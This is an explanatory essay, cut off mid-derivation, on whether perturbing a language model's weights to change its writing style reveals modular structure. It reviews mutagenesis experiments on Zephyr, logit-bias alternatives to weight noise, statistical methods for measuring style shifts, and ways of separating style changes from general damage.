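# Do weight perturbations that change a language model's style reveal modular structure?

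## What it means for style to have a place in the weights

A large language model generates text using billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, but anyone with a copy of the model can change them afterwards, and a deliberate change is called a perturbation. A perturbation can add random noise, delete or rescale some weights, or make an edit designed for a purpose. Researchers perturb weights to find out what they do, roughly as geneticists disable genes. Sometimes a perturbation changes the style of the model's text rather than the facts it can produce. Researchers can then ask whether style depends on a specific part of the weights, and whether that part is a module, a piece of the model with its own function.

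Suppose a model continues the sentence "It had rained for three days" as a short story, but after someone alters a few thousand of its weights, it continues the same sentence as a letter. The altered weights may contain the machinery for stories, or a switch between stories and letters, but there are other possible explanations. Altering almost any few thousand weights by as much might have had the same effect. The alteration might have done general damage, with the letter being one of many effects. Or it might only have made the word "Dear" more likely to come next, and once "Dear" appears, the model writes a letter regardless of what caused the word to appear.

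In *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered blocks of weights in Zephyr, an open model with about seven billion weights. Each block was 64 by 64, or 4,096 weights, which is fewer than one in a million of the model's total. They set every weight in a block to the largest or smallest value in its matrix and ran the model again. Given the words "The life cycle of Drosophila:", the unaltered model explains that fruit flies have four stages and starts a numbered list. With one block altered, it writes free verse that opens with someone staring through a microscope and treats the egg, the embryo and the larva as a series of lessons. With another block altered, it writes a comic dialogue in which one speaker is considering becoming a fly.

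### From weights to words

Zephyr is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. The model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, then the program picks the next token, appends it, and repeats the computation. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to each other token by about 2.7, so a modest change to the logits can reverse which of two closely scored tokens is more likely.

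A language model computes logits from a prompt through a series of layers (Zephyr has 32). For each token, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens through several heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. The MLP block then processes each token's vector separately, computing several thousand intermediate values, called neurons, and combining them into an addition to the stream.

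The weights are the entries of matrices that multiply these vectors. Each layer of Zephyr has seven such matrices: Q, K, V and O in the attention block, and Gate, Up and Down in the MLP block. That makes 224 in all. Only O and Down write directly into the residual stream, and the other five affect it through those two.

A weight can affect the text only through the logits, because the text depends on nothing else the model computes. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so small differences can grow. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship, where changing that one word leads to a very different story. The paper's hypothesis is that generated text contains some forking tokens, where swapping one likely token for another changes the outcome, among many tokens where a swap would change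 only the wording.

### Style, genre, content and competence

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe register, style and genre as different ways of looking at a variety of text. Register concerns features that are common because they suit the situation, such as questions and the words "I" and "you" in conversation. Style, in their narrow sense, concerns features that are just as pervasive but reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as how a letter begins and ends.

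Research on language models needs a broader notion of style that covers how a text is written rather than what it says, including its register, format, tone and sentence form. Genre is then the conventional kind of text, such as a letter, recipe, news report or source code. Biber and Conrad note that genre features may occur only once in a text, often at its beginning or end. This matters for perturbation work because a single token can therefore determine the genre of what follows, though it could hardly determine the average sentence length.

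Genre can change while content stays the same, as when the egg and the larva appear in verse instead of a list. In practice the two often change together, and a crude measure will not separate them. *Creative Priming* (2026) notes that the distance between embeddings, numerical summaries used to compare texts, grows whether a method changes how the model writes or what it says. The paper therefore also counts surface features, including response length, sentence length and the use of headers, bold type and lists. One training method in its comparison, DARLING, lengthened the responses, doubled the use of lists and caused the largest shift in function words, so much of its apparent novelty was a change of style.

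Competence, the ability to get things right, is separate from style, though test scores mix it with format. A model may solve a sum and still fail because it left out the marker that an automatic checker requires. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random weight noise can fix both this kind of formatting error and wrong answers. In the Zephyr experiment, style and competence were partly separate. Some of the altered models that wrote verse answered 21 multiple-choice questions on international law exactly as the original did, and these wrote the best poems. Altered models with low scores struggled to write anything coherent. Even the better ones, however, did noticeably worse than the original when the prompt was a plain factual statement.

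### Four claims that are easy to run together

Several claims lie between "this change turned a list into a poem" and "the model has a poetry module," and each requires more evidence than the one before.

1. Influence: a change to the weights can alter style.
2. Sensitivity: some weights matter more for style than others, in that a small change to them alters a measure of style more than the same change to most weights.
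3. Specificity: those weights matter for style in particular, and not just as much for everything else.
4. Modularity: those weights form a module, a part that serves one function and whose removal largely spares the others.

No published study appears to have established all four for genre.

Weights can influence style without style being especially sensitive to any one of them. Suppose ten thousand weights each add the same small amount of formality. Shifting them all makes the prose formal, even though no single weight matters more than the others. Real edits can be similarly spread out. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) changed the matrices that write into the residual stream in every layer at once. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, GPT-4 judged about 95% of the responses to be in the requested style, averaged over eight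 styles. This is good evidence of influence, but because the edit covers every layer by design, its success cannot show which weights style depends on.

Sensitivity, in turn, may have nothing to do with style. Apple's *The Super Weight* describes single parameters with an outsized effect on a whole model: without its super weight, Llama-7B produces gibberish. A forum experiment, *Superweight surgery*, zeroed one weight in an early Down matrix of the small model OLMo-1B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.4 to 2884.3, and the output fell into loops. Any measure of tone or format would register an enormous change here, so a ranking of weights by their effect on style would put the super weight at or near the top. It would be a mistake to call it a style weight. (The size of a weight is no safer guide. Work in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes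 "interference weights", large connections between components that never interact on real text.)

In Zephyr, altering certain columns of the Down matrix in layer 30 badly disrupts descriptive writing on all three topics that Hu and colleagues tried, but leaves the answers to the law questions identical. This is weak evidence that those columns are specific to descriptive prose, because two thirds of all the matrices after layer 16 could be altered anywhere the experimenters tried without changing the law answers. The law questions are also multiple-choice, so a disturbance could easily go unnoticed.

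Even weights that are specific to one style need not form a module that produces it. Suppose some weights, scattered over many layers, only make "Dear" likelier as an opening. Removing them would make the model start fewer letters and leave its arithmetic unchanged. But if the prompt began with "Dear Anna," the model would still write a good letter, because the greeting, the address to a reader and the sign-off depend on weights that are also used for other kinds of text.

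There is a related problem with the verse-writing blocks, which produced verse when their weights were forced to an extreme. Ablation, which means removing part of a model, usually by setting its weights to zero, shows what the model loses without that part. Forcing the weights to an extreme does not show this. In most of the tests on Zephyr and on Llama2-7b, a second model of similar size and design, extreme values changed the output several orders of magnitude more often than zeros did. A block set to its maximum may send a signal into the residual stream that it never sends in ordinary use, so the resulting verse does not show that the block contributes to verse when its weights are unchanged.

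### Two rivals to the modular reading

A function is localised if it depends mainly on a small, identifiable part of the weights, and distributed if it depends on many weights across the model, none of them specific to it. The verse-writing blocks are small and identifiable, but only the disturbance is known to be local. All layers share one residual stream, so a strong local disturbance can change a process to which the whole network contributes. To show that style itself is localised, one would have to find that equally strong disturbances elsewhere mostly fail to produce it.

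"Distributed" is not quite the opposite of "modular", though people often use the words that way. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two claims get confused: that single neurons are not specialised, and that the computation is not modular. A toy case makes the difference plain. Let $s$ stand for how formal a text is and $c$ for its topic, and let two neurons carry the values

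$$a = \frac{s+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Deleting either neuron impairs both formality and topic. But $s = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, so erasing only that combination removes formality and leaves topic intact, and erasing $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ does the reverse. Saha and colleagues use this pattern, called a double dissociation, as their criterion for a module: each of two interventions impairs one function and spares the other. Their modules are directions in a network's activity, not sets of weights, so a search for special blocks of weights could miss one. Finding such a module also would not show that style has a definite place in the weights.

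The other rival puts the effect at the output. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left a model's weights alone and added a fixed random number to each token's logit, the same at every step and for every prompt. If $b_v$ is the number added for token $v$, the new probabilities are

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{b_v},$$

a lasting preference for some words over others. On most reasoning tasks this did as well as random noise in all the weights, or better. The results concern accuracy, not style. The explanation behind them is more general, though. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ shifts the logits by roughly $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where $J(x)$ records how strongly each logit responds to each weight on input $x$. Where the change sits in the network affects the size and pattern of the shift, but a change almost anywhere produces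 some shift. The modular reading gets into trouble when the part of the shift that matters is much the same on every input, because then a list of favoured words would do the same work with no change to the weights. (The approximation holds only for small changes, and forcing a block of weights to its maximum is not obviously small.)

Several details of the Zephyr experiment fit this rival explanation well. When Hu and colleagues gave one verse-writing model 151 different prompts, 101 of its outputs began with the word "staring". The original model's most common first word was "The", which began 76 outputs. Altered blocks that favour the same unusual first word also tend to share the same rows, even across different matrices and layers. In the usual layout of a Down matrix, a row holds the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream, so blocks in the same rows change the same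 coordinates. A large enough change there could favour the same words from any layer. This is an inference, and Hu and colleagues leave the shared rows unexplained. They also found the same clustering by row in Llama2-7b, where the altered blocks changed the first word but never the form of the text, so the clustering seems to follow the first word rather than the genre.

Changing the choice of one token can change much of the text that follows without adding any ability. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a single internal direction that favours frequent tokens in a small Llama model. On three school mathematics problems, the modified model's text matched the original up to one token, then switched to a continuation that the unmodified model had ranked second or third, and reached the correct answer. The paper presents these examples as illustrations, not proof of the mechanism,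 and they concern reasoning, but verse after "staring" could arise the same way.

Token preferences have limits as an explanation, however. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) tried to impose a style by shifting the logits throughout generation. In its test on scientific papers, stronger shifts made the stylistic fit worse and the outputs more stereotyped. It would be hard to get sustained, varied verse from such a crude method, but a shift that only has to determine the first word avoids this difficulty. One can easily check this for Zephyr by giving the unaltered model the same prompts with "staring" supplied as the first word of the response. If it also writes verse, the altered weights supplied only that word, whereas a return to numbered lists would mean they did more.

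## Measuring whether a weight change altered style

Any reader can see that the style has changed when a numbered list turns into free verse, but smaller changes are harder to detect. A perturbed model might write slightly longer sentences, or format its answer as a letter for one prompt in eight, up from one in twenty. To establish a change like this, a researcher needs many outputs, a measure of style, and a separate check that the model still works, since a damaged model also writes differently.

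### Prompts, samples and seeds

Both versions of the model should get the same prompts, because a different mix of prompts could shift the style by itself. Each prompt also needs several outputs from each version, because a model usually picks its tokens at random. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 completions of a single prompt from an unmodified model and looked for the main directions in which its internal activations varied. In their best model, most of these directions matched stylistic qualities that people had asked to control, such as formality. A sarcastic answer after a perturbation could therefore be one that the original model would sometimes give too.

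Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the output repeatable but leaves only one text per prompt. Some unmodified models also repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely when Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, generated Czech text at temperature zero.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat the comparison as a hypothesis test. They draw $k$ outputs from each version and compute the similarity of pairs. Pairs from the original show how much it varies by itself, and pairs with one output from each version show whether the two differ by more than that. To judge the gap between these two sets of similarities, they pool all $2k$ outputs, shuffle them into two arbitrary groups of $k$, and compute the gap again. If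 $c$ out of $B$ shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

They shuffle outputs rather than pairs because pairs that share an output are correlated. With several prompts, one would shuffle within each prompt.

However, their similarity measure is wrong for style. They compare embeddings because they want to ignore differences of wording, and their example of two equivalent answers is "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A study of style should count those sentences as different. The shuffling works with any measure, so one can substitute a distance between stylistic features. Anyone who screens many perturbations also has to correct for the number of tests, because at a 5% threshold, 1,000 perturbations with no effect would still produce about 50 false positives.

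When the weight change is random noise, the seed is another source of chance. The seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines which weights go up and which go down, and two seeds at the same noise strength can have very different effects. Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the model's refusals of unsafe requests had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 67.6% across seeds, against less than 13% for its capabilities. At 67.6%, an average over five seeds has a standard error of about 30% of its value, and an average over fifty seeds about 10%. These figures don't cover style, which could vary as much as refusals or as little as capabilities, so it is safer to plan for many seeds.

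### What each instrument confuses with style

Linguists have long measured register by counting features. Milička and colleagues used Biber's method, which counts 67 grammatical and lexical features and combines them into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved to informational writing, and another from narrative to non-narrative. If a perturbed model uses fewer past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, its text scores as less narrative. Researchers can also see which features changed. However, counts can miss genre when it depends on a single greeting or sign-off, and part-of-speech taggers also tag gibberish, so incoherent text still gets a score.

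Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of a human text, then compared the continuation with the human one. Human texts also change as they go on, so they divided the average difference on each dimension $d$ by the variation between the two parts of the human text:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(i_d)}.$$

Here $\Delta v_d$ is the human continuation's score minus the model's, and $i_d$ is the score of the second human part minus that of the first. For a perturbed model, the natural baseline would be the difference between two batches of outputs from the unperturbed model. Since a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, $b_d$ measures the strength of the evidence for a shift more than its size. In English, the second human parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first, so a perturbation that only made answers longer could look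 like a change of register. Comparing passages of equal length from the same position avoids this problem.

Trained classifiers can pick up patterns that no list of features contains, but these patterns may have little to do with style. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained language models to sort passages of 20 to 50 words into five genres of novel, including horror and mystery. The best model was over 70% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. On novels absent from training, the two largest models were roughly 50% accurate, so part of what they had learned was specific to particular books. The novels dated from 1726 to 2003, so genre is confounded with period, and Hicke and Mimno suspect that genre depends more on broad topics than on fine linguistic features. With such a classifier, a perturbation that made a model mention ghosts could count as a shift towards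 horror. A useful check is to have the classifier label texts that give the same facts as a list, a letter and a poem.

General-purpose text embeddings have a similar weakness. Mallavarapu and Gu used embeddings of the text alone to look for the main differences among the same 30 completions, and mostly found differences in response length and shared vocabulary.

A language model judge can recognise almost any style someone can name, but its verdicts are hard to check. Mallavarapu and Gu had a Llama model read texts from the two ends of each direction and produce one label, such as "Sarcasm". A judge required to produce a label will do so even when the difference is trivial. To measure how often this happens, an experimenter can mix in pairs where both texts come from the unperturbed model.

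Human readers are the natural standard for style, but they often disagree. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked people which stylistic controls they wanted for a prompt, agreement was 47.2%. Agreement was higher on the narrower task of rating from 1 to 5 how well the judge's labels fitted the texts, where 57.5% of the ratings matched exactly and 90.9% were within one point. But about three quarters of all ratings were 4 or 5, so raters would usually be within one point of each other anyway. Readers should not know which version of the model produced each text, and they should judge style and coherence separately.

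### Separating style from damage

Coherence and content need separate scores because one can fail without the other. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) tested this with models whose adapters, small trained additions to the weights, had memorised certain facts. Gaussian noise raised the average loss on held-out text from 5.52 to 12.20, a severe drop in fluency. At the same noise level, a probe still recovered the facts with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A test of stored facts alone would have missed most of the damage.

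Measures of coherence can penalise a change in style even when the text is intact. A common measure is how predictable the output is to the original model, but good verse is less predictable than a good list. Researchers who use such a score to discard broken outputs should first check that it does not exclude intact verse, letters or other genres in the study. The score can also miss broken outputs, since text that repeats one sentence endlessly is very predictable.

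Even on a fixed task, the scoring method can change how much damage noise appears to do, as Badkur and Dak found with Llama-3.1. With noise of strength 0.2, the model retained 82.2% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, but 45.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they added noise to one component at a time, different kinds of ability seemed to depend on different components, but a control suggested that the scoring method could explain this pattern. With noise of strength 2.0 in the attention block of layer 29, the model retained 47.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU under log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options without making the model write anything. When the model had to generate its answer, it retained 4.4%, and the scoring program could not extract an answer in 93.1% of cases.

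The gap does not show that the model kept its knowledge and lost only its ability to write, because the two methods have different minimum scores. On a test with four options, guessing earns about 25% under log-likelihood scoring, while generated text with no recognisable answer earns nothing. Log-likelihood scores can also mislead in undamaged models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that on one cybersecurity test, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% by generation, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Each method therefore needs its own baseline from the unperturbed model.

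Answer extraction isn't neutral either. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed set of outputs scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three extraction rules. When extraction fails, the model may have changed style, writing "I would go with the second option" instead of "B", or it may have written nonsense, so someone has to read the failures to tell which. Successfully extracted answers need checking too. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), a model with three-valued weights answered "A" to 98.6% of MMLU questions, so its score of 22.97% may overstate how much ability it lost.

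Studies of style face the same choice of scoring method. Researchers can measure the probability a perturbed model assigns to a letter that a person wrote, or they can have the model generate text and count the letters it produces. The Llama-3.1 result suggests that the first measure could remain normal after the second has fallen sharply, though Badkur and Dak did not test this for style.

### Before and after the first token

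Once a perturbed model has written a few words, its output no longer reflects the change in weights alone. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, met this problem in a study of picture naming. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and asked it to name the object in a picture in one word. In one layer at a time, they selected a fraction of the hidden units and multiplied each associated weight by random noise:

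$$w \leftarrow w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma).$$

The design covered 40 layers, ten fractions of units from 10% to 100%, ten noise standard deviations $\sigma$ from 1.1 to 2.0, 185 pictures and 50 seeds, for a total of 37 million naming attempts. Each seed fixed both the choice of units and the noise. The perturbation is strong enough to change the sign of roughly 18% to 31% of the affected weights, depending on $\sigma$.

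Yang and colleagues compared the model's naming errors with those of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For six of eight response categories, the model tended to have trouble with the same pictures as the patients. The study doesn't measure style, but its design can be applied to style too. The researchers split the 50 seeds into two halves and got almost identical results from each, with reliability above 0.998. They also classified missing responses separately from wrong words, so they did not count a collapse in output as a particular kind of mistake.

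To study the model's uncertainty, they recorded its probabilities for the first generated token. They warn that this has to happen at the first forward pass, the first computation through the perturbed network, before generation begins. After that, the model's own words re-enter as input and "silently" corrupt the measurement. (Their main text describes these measures as covering the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, while the supplement gives only the top ten, which would produce quite different values.)

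Style has to be measured beyond the first token, because sentence length and tone only emerge over a longer text. To separate the direct effect of the altered weights from the effect of earlier tokens, researchers can give the original and perturbed models the same fixed text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. If the probabilities differ only at the opening, while the freely generated texts differ throughout, the perturbation probably changed how the model begins, and the later differences followed from that. If the probabilities differ throughout the fixed text, the altered weights keep influencing the output.

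Yang and colleagues also found that the type of error depended on the severity of the damage. As the probabilities became flatter, errors progressed from related words to nonsense or no response, in the same order whether the noise was in early, middle or late layers. The layer mainly determined how far a given amount of noise moved the model through this sequence. Verse could behave similarly, appearing at moderate damage in any layer. Comparing layers at equal noise might then identify a "verse layer" that was only the layer where that amount of noise did moderate damage. Comparing layers at equal coherence would guard against this error.

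### An example with 200 generations

Suppose a researcher takes 200 outputs from a model before a perturbation and 200 after it, using the same prompts. A classifier labels each text as verse or not, and readers separately mark whether it is coherent. The invented counts are:

| | Coherent verse | Other coherent text | Incoherent, labelled verse | Incoherent, other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 20 | 176 | 0 | 4 |
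| After | 16 | 124 | 28 | 32 |

The classifier's labels alone put verse at 10% before and 22% after, since 16 and 28 make 44 out of 200. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}+\frac{0.22\times0.78}{200}} \approx 0.036,$$

so the increase is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19. It looks as though the perturbation made the model write more verse.

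Without the incoherent outputs, the shares of verse are 20 out of 196 (10.2%) and 16 out of 140 (11.4%). The difference is now 1.2 points, with an interval from about −5.5 to 8, which is too wide to exclude a modest increase in verse. Most of the apparent verse was broken text in short lines. The clear effect is a rise in incoherent outputs from 2% to 30%.

Discarding incoherent outputs can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a different perturbation leaves 20 coherent poems but turns 100 of the other outputs into gibberish. Verse now makes up 20 of the 100 coherent texts, an apparent increase of 9.8 points with an interval from about 1 to 19, though the model has written no extra poems. Reporting verse, other coherent text and incoherent text as shares of all 200 outputs makes this visible.

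These intervals treat the outputs as independent. If the outputs come from 20 prompts with ten samples each, and the claim is meant to cover other prompts, it is better to calculate the change for each prompt and base the interval on the spread of those 20 changes. A claim about noise in general also needs several seeds. If five seeds changed the share of coherent verse by 12, 1, −2, 15 and −1 points, the average change would be 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 15. The two models with the largest increases might well be worth studying, but the experiment would not show that this kind of noise makes verse more common.

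## Random weight noise and changes in format, style and skill

The simplest way to perturb a model is to add random noise to all its weights at once. Gan and Isola found that many noisy copies of a large model score higher than the original on a given task, and that part of the improvement comes from a change in answer format. If noise can improve the answer format by chance, it might also change the genre the model writes in. However, Gan and Isola and two later papers that re-examined their result measured task scores, answer formats and a few simple behaviours, but not literary genre.

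### Noisy copies that score higher

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights. A noisy copy has the weights

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I),$$

where each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The noise in the picture-naming study multiplied each weight, so large weights moved further. Here every weight moves by the same amount on average.

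Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that such a copy beats the original's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr\left[\,s(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\right].$$

If 120 out of 1,000 noisy copies gain five points or more, the density at five points is 12%. With $\sigma = 0.005$, density rose with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, no noisy copy of the smallest model matched or beat the original, while 64% of the copies of the largest did. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

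Those two pairs of figures use a margin of zero, which is a weak standard. If noise didn't change a model's overall ability but only changed which questions it got right, about half the copies would still match or beat the original. The rise from 0% to 64% therefore shows mainly that larger models tolerate the noise. The densities at higher margins, which also rose with size, are better evidence of improvement.

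Are the good copies good at everything, or does each have its own speciality? To find out, Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks. Four were mathematical (Countdown, GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench), and the others were programming (MBPP), chemistry (USPTO) and a task based on short stories (ROCStories). They ranked the perturbations on each task, computed the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the ranks on tasks $j$ and $k$, and subtracted the average correlation from 1:

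$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j \ne k} C_{jk}.$$

They call $D$ spectral discordance, and $M$ is the number of tasks. If the perturbations ranked in the same order on every task, $D$ would be 0. If a perturbation's rank on one task were unrelated to its rank on another, $D$ would be 1. With seven tasks, $D$ cannot exceed about 1.17. In the Qwen2.5 family, $D$ rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, which gain on some tasks and lose on others, and that this specialisation increases with model size.

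But random error in the scores can also produce a high $D$. Ranks run from first to last even when the differences between models are tiny. If 500 equally capable models took seven tests with some random error in the scores, their ranks on different tests would be unrelated and $D$ would be close to 1. In a small model, noise that does general damage lowers $D$, because the worst-damaged copies do badly at everything. $D$ could therefore rise with size just because noise does less general damage to larger models. One could test whether the ranks reflect more than chance by splitting each task's questions into two halves and checking whether a perturbation's rank on one half predicts its rank on the other.

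Dufour and colleagues give some evidence that luck affects which perturbations score best. They perturbed OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and selected the noisy copies that did best on 200 Countdown problems. The best copy gained 11 points on those problems but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new problems, copies from the top 50 averaged 69.7%, copies chosen at random averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%. For this model and task, a high rank therefore mostly reflected luck on the selection problems. Anyone who screens thousands of perturbations for ones that write verse will face the same problem, and should check the selected ones again on new prompts.

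A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests more about genre than their benchmarks do. They trained a small network to continue several types of curve, including sine waves, straight lines and square waves, from a short opening stretch. Adding noise to its weights changed the continuations, which followed the types of curve in its training data. When a network was trained only on straight lines, its continuations varied very little under noise. So noise can switch a network between kinds of continuation it learned in training when the opening fits more than one. In text, "It had rained for three days" is such an opening, since it could begin a story or a letter.

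### How much of the improvement is format

To make practical use of noisy copies, Gan and Isola typically drew 5,000, scored each on 200 training examples, kept the best 50, and took a majority vote among their answers. On GSM8K, they then asked how much of the gain came from format, specifically from putting four hash signs before the final number, as a strict checker required.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3,000 copies and 50 voters, the vote got 86.7% of the 1,319 test problems right. On 19.0% of the problems, the vote corrected an answer in which the original model had the right number but was marked wrong because of its format. On another 12.3%, the original had the wrong number and the vote had the right one. The vote got 0.7% wrong that the original had got right. By this count, about three fifths of the newly correct answers came from fixing the format. Format also explained a large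 part of the gains from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, so the effect isn't specific to random noise.

The split depends heavily on the checker. The figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under strict checking ($86.7 - 19.0 - 12.3 + 0.7 = 56.1$), but the paper's main results report 79.8% on GSM8K for the same unperturbed model. Much of that gap may come from how strictly each analysis treated the marker, and a more lenient rule would shrink the 19.0%.

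The 12.3% is not clean evidence of better reasoning either, because it comes from comparing a 50-way vote with a single answer. In a later test of the same model by Dufour and colleagues, the original scored 81.0%, a vote among 50 noisy copies scored 87.9%, and a vote among 50 random samples from the original scored 88.5%. Voting without weight noise was therefore enough to get the improvement. To learn how noise affects a model's format or skill, one would have to break down the outputs of individual noisy copies.

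Gan and Isola list the ROCStories task under creative writing, but it doesn't measure how well or in what style a model writes stories. Their prompt gives the model five shuffled sentences and asks it to reply with only the letters of the correct order. On this task OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 0.5 points, while the version of OLMo-3-7B without instruction training gained 40.4, going from 24.1% to 64.5%. Some of that larger gain could again come from format, because a model without instruction training may often fail to reply with letters only, but nobody has broken down the gain.

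Gan and Isola's closest experiment to a change of style used images. They made perturbed copies of Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from descriptions, had GPT-5.2 score each copy's images for how well they matched the word "blue" or "yellow", and kept the top-scoring copies. They describe "colour thickets", regions of weight space that favour one colour palette, and show examples for prompts as different as a corgi astronaut and a bowl of ramen. Their evidence is a gallery of samples, and they don't report how common such copies are. A tint is also about the simplest change of style an image can have, since it can be nearly the same for every picture.

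### The same gains without changing any weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the benchmark gains and then asked how much of the perturbation they could remove. They call the general procedure perturb-select-vote. It makes many altered versions of a model, keeps those that do best on a small labelled set, and combines their answers by vote. Gan and Isola's method is the case that adds noise to every weight.

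They first confined the noise to one layer (a "decoder block") at a time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scores 66.6% on Countdown, and the vote reaches 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Noise in any single layer recovered much of that gain, and noise in later layers recovered the most. Then they perturbed only one component of the first layer at a time. The matrices that write into the residual stream recovered the full gain. The V matrix and the matrices that feed the MLP recovered 96–99%, and Q and K, which determine the attention pattern, recovered 85–89%.

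Finally, they left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the logits, different for each version of the model. The accuracies below are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 versions and 50 voters for each kind of perturbation.

| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights | Fixed logit bias | Vote over ordinary samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
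| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| ROCStories | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between weight noise and logit bias in 22 of 28 comparisons. Logit bias did better in three of the others, all on mathematical tasks, and worse in three, two on ROCStories and one on USPTO. In nine of twelve cases, combining the two perturbations did no better than using the stronger one alone. They conclude that the gains come from varied outputs, selection and voting, and do not require experts hidden in the nearby weights.

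This is a strong objection to inferring weight-space experts from the gains, but it is less decisive about location. Voting over ordinary samples of the unaltered model reaches 92.0% on Countdown, so almost any source of variety brings the score on that task close to the same ceiling. Every component of the first layer recovers at least 85% of the gain, perhaps partly because the test is too easy to tell the components apart. The differences were larger in a weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. Perturbing the whole first layer added 11.8 points, while perturbing single components added between 1.1 (the small bias terms of the keys) and 7.6 (the V matrix).

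Voting is also a poor way to measure style because it discards everything in a text except the final answer. Two perturbations could affect the prose quite differently and still give identical votes. Dufour and colleagues note that the procedure needs answers that can be compared, which limits its use in open-ended writing.

Part of their analysis does bear on style, because a fixed bias makes repeated choices more consistent. Suppose tokens A and B compete twice in a text, with A ahead by 0.4 logits the first time and B ahead by 0.4 the second time. With fresh noise at each step, as in ordinary sampling, the model uses the same token both times in 48% of texts. If the random bias stays the same at both steps, the share is 80%. (Both figures assume Gumbel noise, which reproduces ordinary sampling exactly.) A bias that favours "I" over "one", or contractions over full forms, would show up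 throughout a text and look like a consistent style, although nothing inside the network has changed.

### Why the location of the noise may matter little

The first-order approximation with which Dufour and colleagues explain their results can be derived in two steps. Write $\ell_v(\theta)$ for the logit of token $v$ after some fixed text $x$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell_v(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) = \ell_v(\theta) + \sigma \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial \theta_j}\,\varepsilon_j + O(\sigma^2).$$

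Collecting the derivatives into the matrix $J(x)$, with one row per token and one column per weight, and dropping the terms of order $\sigma^2$, gives

$$\ell(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) \approx \ell(\theta) + \sigma J(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

To see what this implies about location, consider the gap $g = \ell_B - \ell_A$ between two competing tokens. The noise changes it by $\sigma \sum_j (\partial g/\partial\theta_j)\,\varepsilon_j$. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance

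$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

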